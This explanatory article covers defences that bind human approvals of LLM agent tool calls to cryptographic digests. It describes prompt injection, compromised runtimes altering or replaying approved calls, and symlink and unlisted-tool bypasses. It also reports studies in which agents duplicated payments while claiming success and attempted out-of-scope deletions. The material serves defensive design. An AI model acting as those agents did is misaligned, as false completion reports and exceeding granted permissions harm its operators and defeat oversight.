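# Hash-and-bind defences for LLM tool calls and retrieved text

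## What problem does binding an approval to an exact call solve?

A hash-and-bind defence is a security check for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. When a person or a policy approves an action, trusted code computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of that exact action. Just before the action runs, trusted code computes the fingerprint again and blocks the action if the two differ. A system can also fingerprint a passage of text when scanning it for hidden instructions, and later withhold the passage if its fingerprint no longer matches.

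### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, so developers connect it to tools, which are functions in ordinary software, to let it do things like send an email or move money. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the usual loop. The developer lists the available tools, each with a name and a schema for its arguments. The model may respond with a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name, the arguments in JSON (a common text format for data) and an identifier. The application runs the code and sends the output back under the same identifier. The model then returns an answer or another tool call.

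The model therefore only proposes calls. The executor holds the credentials and carries them out. Careful designs put a gateway between the two, which is trusted code that receives each proposed call and prepares it for approval. The runtime is the rest of the system, which assembles the model's input, keeps the history and passes calls along.

Suppose a company's accounts agent reads a supplier's invoice for 20 euros, checks the company's payments handbook for the rule on small invoices, and proposes the call `pay_invoice` with payee `V-17`, amount `20` and currency `EUR`. An employee reviews and approves the call. The executor then receives a call with the same tool, payee and currency, but with the amount `2000`. Whether the company loses 1,980 euros depends on which details of the call the approval covered.

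The amount could change in several ways. After a restart, a bug in the runtime could rebuild the call from the wrong field of the invoice. An attacker who controls the runtime could change the amount on purpose. Text in the invoice could also lead the model to change it, because whatever a tool returns goes into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The supplier's invoice and the handbook passage both end up there, next to the company's own instructions.

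Prompt injection is text in the content a model reads that steers the model as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to the fact that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It describes filters, special training and markings around the data as attempts to add that distinction on top of the underlying technology. The guidance suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority.

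Models have become much harder to steer with prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives test results from July 2026 in which attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 worked in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios. But Schneier also holds that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case. An accounts department accepts documents from anyone who can send an invoice and can't limit attackers to fifteen attempts, which is a reason to add a control that still works when the model has gone wrong.

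### What an ordinary approval leaves open

Agent systems commonly pause before an action so that a person, or increasingly another model, can approve it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. Products differ considerably in what the approval refers to.

Some approval mechanisms tie an approval to a tool rather than to the exact command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval mechanisms, lists ChatGPT Actions and the interrupt function in LangChain, an agent framework, among these. In the accounts example, such an approval of `pay_invoice` covers every payee and every amount.

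Other approvals cover a period of time or a pattern. *Manage approvals and permissions*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, describes approvals that last for one use, for the session or indefinitely. The user can approve an exact terminal command or a prefix such as `npm run build`, which also covers commands with other arguments after the prefix. Programmers have good reason to want these broader approvals, because users who are asked about every build soon start clicking without reading. A similarly broad approval for payments would allow the 2,000-euro payment.

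Approving a call identifier also leaves the arguments free to change. The identifier lets the application pair a result with a request and carries no information about the arguments. If the approval store records only that the identifier was approved, and the executor takes the arguments from the runtime's memory, the amount can change while the identifier stays the same. A one-time code typed in by the user has the same problem because, as Kodathala and colleagues note, the code doesn't specify what it approves and can end up attached to any call.

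The data platform Snowflake is stricter. Under its *Permission modes*, an approval applies to the specific statement on the screen, and Snowflake prompts the user again if the procedure, argument or target is different. The accounts department wants this behaviour, but still needs a way to enforce it when the component passing the call along may have altered the call.

### Time of check and time of use

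Security engineers have long called the fault in the accounts example a gap between time of check and time of use. A program checks something and later uses it as though the check still held. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, guidance for banks and developers from a software security non-profit, describes the payment version, in which a badly built system authorises the initial transaction and executes a different one. It recommends invalidating the authorisation whenever the transaction data change and placing a final control gate directly before execution.

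In research on agents, the phrase usually refers to changes in the outside world. *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study of the problem in agents built on language models. It examines cases where an agent validates a file or a web service's response, which then changes before the agent acts on it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports follow-up work that found the same race in ten open-source browser agents, because a page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

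*Mind the Gap* proposes having a model reword the user's request so that the agent acts in a single step or confirms the state immediately before acting. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use Attacks Against LLMs* (2025), combining this with state monitoring and tool fusing still left a time-of-check time-of-use vulnerability in 8% of executed runs, down from 12%. Rewording also depends on the agent following the new wording, which is unreliable when an attacker may have steered the agent.

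A fingerprint of a call's arguments detects a value changed from 20 to 2,000 after approval. But if someone edits the bank account on file for supplier V-17 after approval, the arguments stay the same, so the fingerprint detects the edit only if it also covers the version of that supplier record.

### Digests, authentication codes and signatures

The fingerprint is a digest, the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns an input of practically any length into 256 bits, and a change of one character in the input gives an unrelated-looking output. The function works on bytes, so the gateway first has to write the call as one agreed byte sequence, its canonical form. Call the canonical form of the approved call *c* and that of the call at the executor *c′*. With H for the hash function, the executor goes ahead only if

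H(*c′*) = H(*c*).

Inferring that two calls are equal because their digests match relies on collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Such pairs must exist for SHA-256, because there are far more possible inputs than its 2²⁵⁶ outputs, but finding one by generic search would take on the order of 2¹²⁸ hash computations, which is infeasible.

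A digest alone does not show who approved a call. The hash function is public and needs no key, so an attacker can compute the digest of the 2,000-euro call as easily as the gateway can. If the attacker can also write to the store of approved digests, they can add that digest and the call will pass the comparison. The system must therefore keep its approval records where the agent cannot change them, or protect them with a key.

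A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only holders of a shared secret key can compute or check. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), an architecture for separating agents from the actions they propose, uses the standard construction HMAC-SHA256 and gives the key only to the trusted components. This suits a company checking its own payments. It is less useful in a dispute, because anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so an auditor cannot tell whether the approver or the server produced it.

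The approver creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but not forge one. An earlier system by Kodathala issued receipts under a shared key, which proved nothing to third parties. Kodathala and colleagues therefore moved to signatures in a newer system, where a passkey on the user's phone signs a challenge that commits to the digest of the call.

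### Older models of the idea

European payment law has required this kind of binding for years and calls it dynamic linking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) governs how banks authenticate customers who pay online. Article 5 requires that the payer be told the amount and the payee, that the authentication code be specific to both, that the code the bank accepts correspond to the original amount and payee, and that any change to either invalidate the code. A code for paying 20 euros to V-17 is therefore void for a payment of 2,000 euros. Article 4 adds that the bank may accept a code only once. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but its recitals mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the codes.

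The law also allows standing permissions, with limits. A bank may skip strong authentication for payments to a payee on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries, for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for remote payments of up to 30 euros, subject to caps on their running total or number. So the original payment of 20 euros might not have needed a code. The altered payment would have needed one unless V-17 was on the trusted list, in which case the bank could have waived the code for any amount. A broad approval is a choice about risk in banking too, though the regulation at least requires the payer to authenticate when creating the list.

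These rules supplement the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which a new package is about to replace. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, the European Parliament's vote is provisionally set for 14 December 2026, and most of the new provisions will apply only from late 2028 or 2029.

An amount and a payee are enough to describe most payments, but not tool calls in general. An email, for example, has recipients, blind copies, a body and attachments, and changing any of them can do harm. Kodathala and colleagues therefore use dynamic linking as a template and extend it to cover the complete effect of the call. By their criterion, an approval protects an action only if someone who has compromised the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that executes.

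Binding an approval to an exact call also draws on a principle from digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign". OWASP applies it to payments by requiring that the user be able to identify and acknowledge the significant data, such as the target account and the amount, as part of authorising the transaction. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that the phrase is strictly false, because a signer never sees the signed bits, only one of their possible representations on a screen. For the accounts agent, this means that a correct digest of a 2,000-euro call does not help if the approval window shows 20 euros.

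"Hash-and-bind" is a descriptive label for these designs, as the literature has not settled on one term. Ma and Schmid use the term "request binding", Kodathala and colleagues use "effect binding", and Microsoft's design for its agent governance toolkit uses "action-bound approval". All three tie a decision to a digest of the canonical call.

### The threat model

A threat model states which parts of a system an attacker may control and which parts the defence relies on. Ma and Schmid's threat model includes two attackers, one who can only plant instructions in content that the agent retrieves, and one who fully controls the runtime and can fabricate requests, alter recipients, mix sessions or reuse old approvals. Against both, their design relies on an honest gateway, policy engine, executor and store of protected data. Kodathala and colleagues divide the system in nearly the same way. They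 assume the attacker controls the agent's whole host machine and every channel the agent can write to, including the chat with its owner, and they trust the gateway's separate host and the user's phone.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) checks tool calls against formally verified rules. The host intercepts each proposed call and treats it as untrusted data, and the model never writes policy rules or approval records. A note in a retrieved document claiming that the customer has already agreed therefore cannot authorise the call. The host instead checks its own records for a single-use confirmation tied to the exact proposal and to the state of the underlying data.

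The defence depends heavily on two of the assumptions. First, every route to the outside world must pass through the executor. If the accounts agent also has a browser logged in to the company's bank, it can pay without presenting a digest. Second, the trusted parts must not be compromised, since an attacker who holds the executor's credentials doesn't need an approval. Ma and Schmid state that their guarantees do not hold if the gateway or the executor is compromised.

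Binding also doesn't guarantee that the approver will make the right decision. Suppose text in the supplier's invoice steers the model before any approval, so that the agent proposes 2,000 euros from the start. The gateway prepares that call, the screen shows the true amount, and a hurried member of staff approves it. The executor then makes the payment because the digests match.

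## How does the executor check a call against its approval?

In SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid divide the check into two stages. The gateway prepares a call for approval in PREVIEW, and the executor looks for a matching, unused approval in COMMIT. Their protocol is useful to follow because they list every check.

### Preparing the approval

The runtime starts by proposing an action. In SecureClaw it supplies only the kind of action and the inputs. The gateway adds the facts that the runtime shouldn't be able to choose, such as whose authority the agent is using. Otherwise a compromised runtime could take a payment from a trainee's session and submit it as the finance director's. The result is a request with five fields:

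request = (intent, caller, session, inputs, ctx)

| Field | Contents | Invoice example | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| intent | The kind of action | `pay_invoice` | Runtime |
| inputs | The tool's arguments, including references to stored documents | Payee `V-17`, amount `20`, currency `EUR` | Runtime |
| caller | The authenticated person or service the agent acts for | The accounts employee who started the task | Gateway |
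| session | The interaction the request belongs to | This afternoon's invoice run | Gateway |
| ctx | Other facts that affect what the action does or whether the rules allow it | Versions of V-17's supplier record and of the payment policy | Gateway |

A fact missing from the request can change without changing the digest, so the choice of fields matters a great deal.

The gateway writes the request in its canonical form and computes the digest

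h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(request)).

Canon is the function that produces the canonical form, and k is a secret key that only SecureClaw's trusted components hold. The digest of the 20-euro payment is h1. The gateway passes the request to a policy engine, which allows or denies it under the company's rules. For a risky action, the system also asks the user to confirm. If the request passes, trusted code stores an approval record with h1, the approver, the scope, an expiry time and a status showing whether the approval has been used.

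In SecureClaw this record is an authorisation artefact that the executor can verify. It contains a fresh action identifier, a program identifier, the digest, a time window and the decision, all protected by a MAC. Any user confirmation must name the same action identifier and digest, so a click meant for one payment can't confirm another.

### Checking it at the executor

In simplified form, with the approval records in a trusted store, the two stages look like this:

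```
prepare(proposal):                      # gateway
    request = add_trusted_context(proposal)
    h = HMAC_SHA256(k, canon(request))
    if decide(request) is not ALLOW: refuse
    id = new_unique_id()
    save(id, h, approver, scope, expiry, status=APPROVED)
    return id

execute(id, call):                      # executor
    request = add_trusted_context(call)
    record = load(id)
    if record is missing: refuse
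    if HMAC_SHA256(k, canon(request)) != record.h: refuse
    if now >= record.expiry: refuse
    if not swap(id, APPROVED -> CONSUMED): refuse
    run(request)
```

If the runtime changes the amount to 2,000, the executor computes a digest, h2, that doesn't match h1 in the record, so it refuses the call. It also refuses if the runtime moves the call to another session, because the executor takes the session from an authenticated source. If someone has edited V-17's supplier record since the approval, the new version number changes the digest and the executor refuses the call.

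The `swap` step checks that the status is still approved and changes it to consumed in one indivisible operation. The executor compares the digests before this step, so an attacker can't use up an employee's approval by submitting an altered call. It runs the tool only after consuming the approval, so a crash between the two steps means the payment isn't made, which is easier to fix than a payment made twice.

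SecureClaw's executor performs eight checks before running an action. It verifies the artefact's MAC, confirms that the artefact names this action identifier, program and digest, and compares the digest with its own. It then checks the time window, whether the action identifier is unused, whether the decision was to allow, and whether any required confirmation is present. Finally, it applies any checks specific to the tool or to the stored documents that the call mentions. If any check fails, the action doesn't run, and the agent receives a message from a fixed set of templates. The message has a reason code and may include a suggestion, such as saving a draft, so that the agent can continue with the task without learning anything confidential from the refusal.

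### Who can forge an approval, and who can verify one

A plain SHA-256 digest identifies a call but can't show that anyone approved it, because an attacker can compute one too. SecureClaw's keyed digest, h, doesn't show approval either, because the gateway computes it before the policy engine decides, and so denied requests also have valid digests. The artefact therefore carries its own MAC, made with a separate key. The key in h does help with privacy, since someone who finds a plain SHA-256 digest in a log can hash likely payments until one matches.

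There are three common ways to add evidence of approval:

| Evidence | Who can forge an approval | Who can verify one |
|---|---|---|
| Bare digest, for comparison | Anyone | Nobody, because it contains no evidence of approval |
| Record in a trusted store | Anyone who can write to the store | Anyone who can read the store and trusts its operator |
| MAC | Anyone who holds the secret key, including every verifier | Only holders of that key |
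| Digital signature | Only holders of the private key | Anyone with the public key |

A MAC can stop an altered payment as well as a signature can. Kodathala and colleagues modelled their approval protocol in Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols, and then replaced the user's passkey signature with a shared-key MAC. Tamarin still verified that the executed call was the approved one, that each approval worked only once and that the agent could not approve its own calls. The protocol lost only non-repudiation, the ability to prove to an outsider who had approved the call.

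What a signature proves depends on who holds the private key. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes signatures for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The system puts each tool request in a manifest, checks it against policy, and signs it with a key kept in protected hardware. An auditor can confirm that the signing service accepted the manifest, but not that any person saw it. Kodathala and colleagues keep the private key on the user's phone, so a signature is evidence that the user's device approved the call.

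Signatures also help when the tool belongs to another organisation. In one mode of Kodathala and colleagues' system, the gateway issues a short-lived signed token containing the call's digest, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a token identifier. The receiving service needs only the gateway's public key to verify the token. But it must also record which token identifiers it has already received, because the signature remains valid when a token is reused.

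### Running the stored call or comparing a new one

The executor can get the arguments from the gateway's stored copy or from the agent. In Kodathala and colleagues' main design, the gateway keeps the whole call and gives the agent only an opaque approval identifier. After the user approves, the agent returns the identifier and the gateway runs the stored call. The agent doesn't need to resend the arguments, but if it does and their digest differs from the approved one, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing.

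SecureClaw's executor instead recomputes the digest of the request presented at commit, and runs the request only if that digest matches the one in the authorisation artefact.

Running the stored call is safer than comparing digests if there is a mistake in the canonical form. Suppose a bug gives the 20-euro and 2,000-euro payments the same digest. An executor that compares digests would accept the altered call, but one that runs the stored call would still pay 20 euros. Running the stored call also avoids refusals when the agent writes the same arguments slightly differently the second time.

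The drawback is that the store must hold every argument, including confidential ones, until the user decides. Anyone who can alter the store can alter the payment, unless the executor also checks the stored call against a digest or signature protected elsewhere. A stored call can also go out of date while it waits for approval, so the executor still has to check the version of V-17's supplier record.

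Comparison suits systems where the gateway and executor run separately and the executor needs only a short artefact as proof of approval. It places stricter requirements on the canonical form. Ma and Schmid's security proof assumes that the gateway and executor use identical rules and that any two requests with the same canonical form have the same external effect.

SecureClaw also combines the two approaches when it handles confidential documents. The agent's call contains a reference to a stored invoice, and the executor replaces the reference with the invoice only after all the approval checks pass. The digest must therefore cover the invoice's version as well as its reference.

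### Nonces, expiry and single use

Suppose the executor has paid V-17 its 20 euros and the runtime submits the same call again, which security engineers call a replay. Both calls have the digest h1, so comparing digests can't detect the replay.

An expiry time limits replays but does not prevent them. Jamshidi and colleagues bound the chance of a successful replay by ε/T, where T is how long a manifest stays valid and ε is the uncertainty in the system's clocks and network delays. This bound covers only manifests accepted outside their validity period, so doubling T halves the bound even though it gives an attacker twice as long to reuse a valid manifest. Preventing reuse within the period requires a separate control.

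Even a simple time check can fail. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that authenticated records with a MAC before adding them to an agent's memory. The monitor accepted a record dated 600 seconds in the future because its computed age was negative and therefore below the maximum. Only someone with the key could have made such a record. Leong fixed the fault by rejecting records dated more than five seconds ahead.

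The usual defence against replays is a nonce, a value used only once. The gateway gives each approval its own nonce or unique identifier, and the executor keeps a list of those already used. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the phone signs a challenge containing the digest, the approval identifier and a nonce, so nobody can move the signature to another approval. When they removed the step that marks an approval as used from their Tamarin model, the single-use property failed, but every other property they tested still held. An executor therefore needs code to limit each approval to one use as well as code to bind it to a call.

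The executor must check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of the executor could both read the status as approved and both pay before either records the use. Ma and Schmid also require the mark to survive a crash.

Keeping the mark that shows an approval has been used in the executor's own store prevents a restored run from using the approval again. Many agent frameworks save the state of a run so that they can resume it later. If that saved state includes the mark, restoring an earlier copy makes a used approval look unused. Kodathala and colleagues got approved calls to execute twice this way.

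### Two identical payments

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer that uses the digest to recognise duplicate requests. The first request with a given digest moves its ledger entry from empty to pending, and the decision then makes the entry final. Requests with the same digest that arrive while the entry is pending wait and receive the same decision. Fatmi sent one million copies of a request through 64 parallel workers and observed no double execution. This tests the race between executors that a simple read-then-write check would not prevent.

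Some repeated calls are legitimate. In Fatmi's worked example, the canonical form of an email contains the tool, recipient, subject and body, so an identical reminder sent every Monday has the same digest each time. If V-17 charges 20 euros a month, the May and June payments also share a digest, unless the request contains something like an invoice number. Allowing only one execution per digest would block the June payment, while reusing the May decision would pay it without a new approval.

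The digest identifies only the content of an action, so the system needs a separate identifier for each instance. SecureClaw's gateway returns a new action identifier for every request it previews, and the executor marks that identifier as used, so the same digest can appear again. The May and June payments have the same content but different identifiers, and each needs its own approval.

A hash that includes the time can fail to distinguish retries from new calls. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes a key for recognising retries by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, its payload and a time bucket (a timestamp rounded to some interval). With one-hour buckets, two separate but identical payments at 10:05 and 10:40 would get the same key, while a payment attempted at 10:59 and retried at 11:01 would get two different keys.

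Payment companies solve this with an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender chooses for one operation and repeats on every retry. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a simulated billing service that follows the rules of the payments company Stripe. The service uses the key to identify the instance and compares the parameters to detect changed content. If a key arrives again with the same parameters, the service returns the result of the original charge. If the parameters differ, it rejects the request.

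### When nobody knows whether the call worked

If the connection times out after the executor consumes the approval and sends the payment request, the bank may have paid V-17, may still be processing the request, or may never have received it. The executor could pay twice if it resends the request, or leave V-17 unpaid if it gives up.

*LEANGUARD* records a dispatch reservation before it calls the tool, then records the outcome as successful, failed or unknown. A single-use operation becomes unavailable as soon as the reservation exists. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and any quota the call used still counts as used. The system doesn't retry the call automatically. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, similarly consumes the permit for an exact call before calling the tool and doesn't restore it if the tool fails.

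Both designs allow at most one attempt per approval, so a lost payment stays unpaid until someone investigates or approves a new one.

Li proves that checking the bank's records and paying again if the payment is missing can't always work. Suppose the request was lost in one case and is only delayed in another. A procedure that always completes the lost payment within some time T must send it again within T. If the delay is longer than T plus the time the records take to update, the records look identical in both cases during that period, so the procedure also sends a second payment in the delayed case and the company pays twice. Waiting solves the problem only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and few do.

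Li also tested this on nine recent models. When the payment or other action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked first, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, the same models duplicated it in 56%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task.

An idempotency key removes the dilemma, because the service carries out at most one request with each key, however late the original arrives. When Li made every action accept a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had always left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. This is a good reason to have trusted code attach the key, and when Li did so, agents completed the task without duplicates in 99% of runs. An executor could use the approval's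 identifier as the key. It could then retry a timed-out payment under the same approval, because every attempt would belong to the same instance. If the service doesn't accept keys, it is safer to hold the reservation and ask a person.

### Checking a call against a broader permission

An executor can also check a call against a range of permitted actions. Leong's study, first posted in August 2026 and heavily corrected in October, tested this with capability tokens, which are authenticated permissions for a limited set of actions. One token allowed deletions only inside a temporary folder.

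The runtime issued the token before calling the model and kept it out of the model's context. When the model produced a deletion call, the monitor compared the path in the call's arguments with the folder named in the token. It ignored any claims about the model's authority in its output. Leong ran the test with three models on a real directory tree and compared the list of files before and after each run.

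The models made 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the monitor blocked all of them. In 34 of these, the path appeared to be inside the folder but led elsewhere through a symbolic link, a file-system shortcut. Comparing only the text of the paths would have allowed all 34. The monitor blocked them because it followed the link before comparing. The executor therefore has to work out what the path refers to, as well as take the path from the actual call.

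Leong describes this as a test of whether deterministic checks work as written. The test doesn't estimate how they would hold up against an attacker who adapts to them, and it didn't include simultaneous requests. The clearest risk it showed came from the breadth of the permission. When a planted instruction asked for a deletion inside the permitted folder, the agent carried it out in 31 of 42 trials, and the token correctly allowed it. An approval for one exact path would at least have required someone to approve that deletion.

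### No other path to the tool

Ma and Schmid bound the chance that an attacker who controls the runtime can make the executor accept a request nobody authorised, a changed version of an authorised request, or the same authorisation twice. That chance is at most the probability of forging a MAC plus the probability of finding two requests with the same digest, and both are negligible.

However, the proof assumes, among other things, that the executor consumes approvals atomically and that every tool with external effects can be called only through the executor. Security engineers call the second condition complete mediation, and the rest of the protocol depends on it.

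The practical way to achieve complete mediation is to control the credentials. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes code and asks a reviewer to approve merging it. Only the component that validates the approval may hold the credential for merging. If the agent has a copy, it can call the merge service directly and skip the review. In the accounts department, the executor should likewise hold the only credential for the bank's payment service. Ma and Schmid point out that filtering the arguments of calls can't substitute for controlling credentials, because some consequential tools take no arguments.

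Fatmi tested whether direct tool calls could get past an executor that accepts only calls carrying an approval artefact for the right digest. All 10,000 direct calls failed, as did 10,000 calls made through a different software library. Fatmi also reports a coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, where coverage is one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid artefact. Read literally, this means about seven in 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test deliberately introduced, but an executor that refuses calls when something goes wrong should have blocked those too.

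A new tool can also escape the check if it isn't on the monitor's list of privileged tools. In Leong's tests, one model called an unlisted code-execution tool three times. The calls did nothing because the sandbox only returned a placeholder result, but in a live system with a working tool, they would have run unchecked. Ma and Schmid advise operators to keep an explicit inventory of every interface that can carry out an external action.

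## What must the digest cover?

The security proof by Ma and Schmid assumes that the request contains every fact that can change what an action does in the outside world. Their examples include recipients, channels, object identifiers, policy versions and the versions of stored objects. The full list depends on the tool. For the 20-euro payment, one way to build the list is to remove one fact at a time from the request and ask what could then change without changing the digest.

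### The basic fields

| Field | Invoice example | What could change if the system left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `pay_invoice` | The approval would also match `pay_monthly`, a tool that takes the same arguments and repeats the payment |
| Server | The company's own payments server | The call could go to another server that offers a tool called `pay_invoice` |
| Arguments | Payee `V-17`, amount `20`, currency `EUR` | The amount could become 2,000 |
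| Destination | The bank account on file for V-17 | The money could go to a different account |
| Principal | The accounts employee who started the task | The payment could run under a manager's authority, with a higher spending limit |
| Session | This afternoon's invoice run | A different run could use an approval left over from this one |
| Expiry | Five o'clock today | An unused approval could pay the invoice next year, after the supplier has cancelled it |

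The server is the program that offers the tool, and two servers can offer tools with the same name. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, gives an example policy rule that applies only to tools from one named server, so it can't conflict with the rules for other servers. The rule's permission would also have a time limit and a maximum number of uses.

The destination is easy to forget because it often isn't in the arguments. The call to `pay_invoice` contains only `V-17`, and the company's records supply the bank account. Trusted code should therefore add the destination to the request. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies agents that disclose private data through tool calls. It fixes the destination and the tenant (the customer whose part of a shared system the tool uses) when the operator registers the tool, so the model can't change either by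 writing a different value into its call. As in SecureClaw, a user's confirmation applies to a digest of the complete call.

In SecureClaw, the principal is the caller. Expiry describes the approval, not the call, so it usually goes in the approval record, next to the digest.

Ma and Schmid tested their executor with 25 requests and approvals, altering the text, recipient, channel, caller, session and context, among other things. The executor refused all 25 and accepted four legitimate requests. In a separate payment test, it refused a change from $100 to $10,000 and a change of recipient. Both went through when Ma and Schmid switched the check off.

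These tests show that the executor compares the fields it has, but not whether any necessary fields are missing. In three of 629 attack runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the policy allowed an action directed at someone the attacker had chosen. Ma and Schmid classify these failures as a wrong principal or missing context, and conclude that the request needs more detail about the people and objects involved.

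### When the tool behind a name changes

When a call leaves out an optional argument, the tool fills in a default value. A digest of the call doesn't cover that value, because it isn't in the call.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's official MCP server, which lets agents create repositories (project folders for code). If a call doesn't specify visibility, version 1.4.0 of the server creates a private repository and version 1.3.0 creates a public one. A model that has read the description from version 1.4.0 can correctly leave visibility out to create a private repository. If the operator then returns to version 1.3.0 while the call waits for approval, the same call creates a public repository. Similarly, the older of two test releases of Microsoft's Azure server allowed public network access by default, and the newer one didn't.

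Kim and Kang also tested the full path from a commercial model to a purpose-built tool. While OpenAI's coding agent Codex held a call awaiting permission, they changed the tool's default recipient. All 12 calls held during such a change went to the new recipient.

Adding a digest of the tool's description to the request would detect the GitHub change, because the two descriptions differ. It would miss a change to the program that leaves the description the same. One release of the database tool DBHub let a call change data in read-only mode, and a later release with the same description refused that call. The request therefore needs to identify the program as well as its description.

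Kim and Kang's design, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to both. It works in five steps:

1. The gateway sends the tool descriptions to the host, the trusted software that runs the model, with a signed credential for each tool.
2. The host removes the credentials before showing the descriptions to the model, and stores them with that exact copy of the tool list.
3. When the model proposes a call, the host attaches the credential from the list the model saw, even if a newer list has arrived since.
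4. The gateway checks the credential, confirms that this version of the tool is still in service, and reserves it for the call in a single indivisible operation.
5. A last check at the point where the tool acts confirms that the running program and its configuration are the ones the gateway selected.

The credential covers the service, the route to it, the tool's name, a digest of its description, the version of the tool list, the identity of the program, an expiry time and the signing key. The gateway obtains the principal and session separately, outside the model's arguments.

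A program's identity includes more than its code, so the operator signs a manifest that lists the program's digest, its configuration, its feature flags and the versions of other services it depends on. Passwords and keys appear only as version identifiers. The protection depends on the manifest being complete, because any setting the operator leaves out can still change unnoticed.

Tying a call to one exact version has a cost. When the operator retires that version, every call still waiting for approval fails. Formation-consistent dispatch therefore allows the host to name one replacement when the model forms the call. Write *e* for the original version and *R* for a set that is either empty or contains the one replacement. The call may run only on a version in

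*A* = {*e*} ∪ *R*.

Later events can remove a version from *A* but can't add one, and the replacement can run only after the original has fully retired. Before the host adds a replacement to *R*, a verifier checks that the replacement would keep this particular call within its permitted effects:

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects.

The first inclusion depends on a profile of the tool's source code, which a person has to write and review. The verifier checks the second automatically.

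Kim and Kang compared formation-consistent dispatch with simpler rules. They formed six calls under GitHub's version 1.4.0, retired it, and offered version 1.3.0 as the replacement. Three calls explicitly asked for a private repository, and three left the visibility out. Requiring the original version stopped all six calls, as did rejecting the replacement for every call. Accepting the replacement for every call completed all six, but the three that left the visibility out would have created public repositories. Formation-consistent dispatch completed the three explicit calls and required new approval for the other three.

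The comparison used one tool, chosen because its default had changed, so it illustrates the logic but can't show how often the method would help. The profiles also take work to maintain. Kim and Kang's four profiles handled 29 of 32 official releases without edits, and the other three needed human review. In a test across three cloud machines, the checks added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call, far less than a person takes to approve one.

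### Comparing calls with a stored contract

Gupta (2026), in *ToolContractGate*, uses a simpler design. An operator writes a contract for each tool, which sets out what a valid call looks like. The contract also contains a SHA-256 digest of the tool's description file in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services. The gate compares each call with the contract in ten checks:

| Check | Fails when | Default decision |
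|---|---|---|
| Contract | No contract exists for the identifier in the call | Block |
| Version | The contract doesn't allow the requested version | Block |
| Tool name | The call and the contract name different tools | Block |
| Permissions | The caller lacks a required permission | Block |
| Arguments | The arguments don't fit the contract's schema | Block |
| Description file | The file's digest didn't match when the gate started | Block |
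| Side effects | The call declares stronger effects than the contract allows, such as deleting instead of reading | Block |
| Confirmation | The contract requires confirmation and the call declares that there was none | Block |
| Size | The arguments exceed the size limit | Warn |
| Audit class | The call declares a less sensitive class than the contract requires | Review |

If several checks fail, the most severe decision applies. From most to least severe, the decisions are block, review, warn and allow. Review means the call waits for a person, while a warning lets it run. Gupta's program only returns the decision, and the host has to carry it out.

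Gupta tested the gate on 45 constructed calls. It detected all 35 faulty ones, blocking 29, sending three to review and giving warnings for three, which would still have run. It allowed all ten valid calls. Checking only the arguments against the schema detected eight of the 35 faults.

This result doesn't measure the value of the digest, because none of the 35 faults involved a changed description file. When Gupta switched off the digest check, the gate still detected all 35. In a separate test, Gupta edited a description file while the gate was running. The gate's decisions stayed the same until a restart, because it computes the digest only at start-up.

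A matching description file also doesn't prove that the program behind it is unchanged. A tool could keep its name, schema and read-only label but start writing to a database, and its calls would pass all ten checks. The last step in formation-consistent dispatch would catch this if the change came from a new program or a listed setting. Some of Gupta's checks rely on what the call declares about itself. If the call doesn't declare its side effects, the gate skips the side-effect check, so the host has to supply that declaration from a trusted source.

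### Arguments that refer to something else

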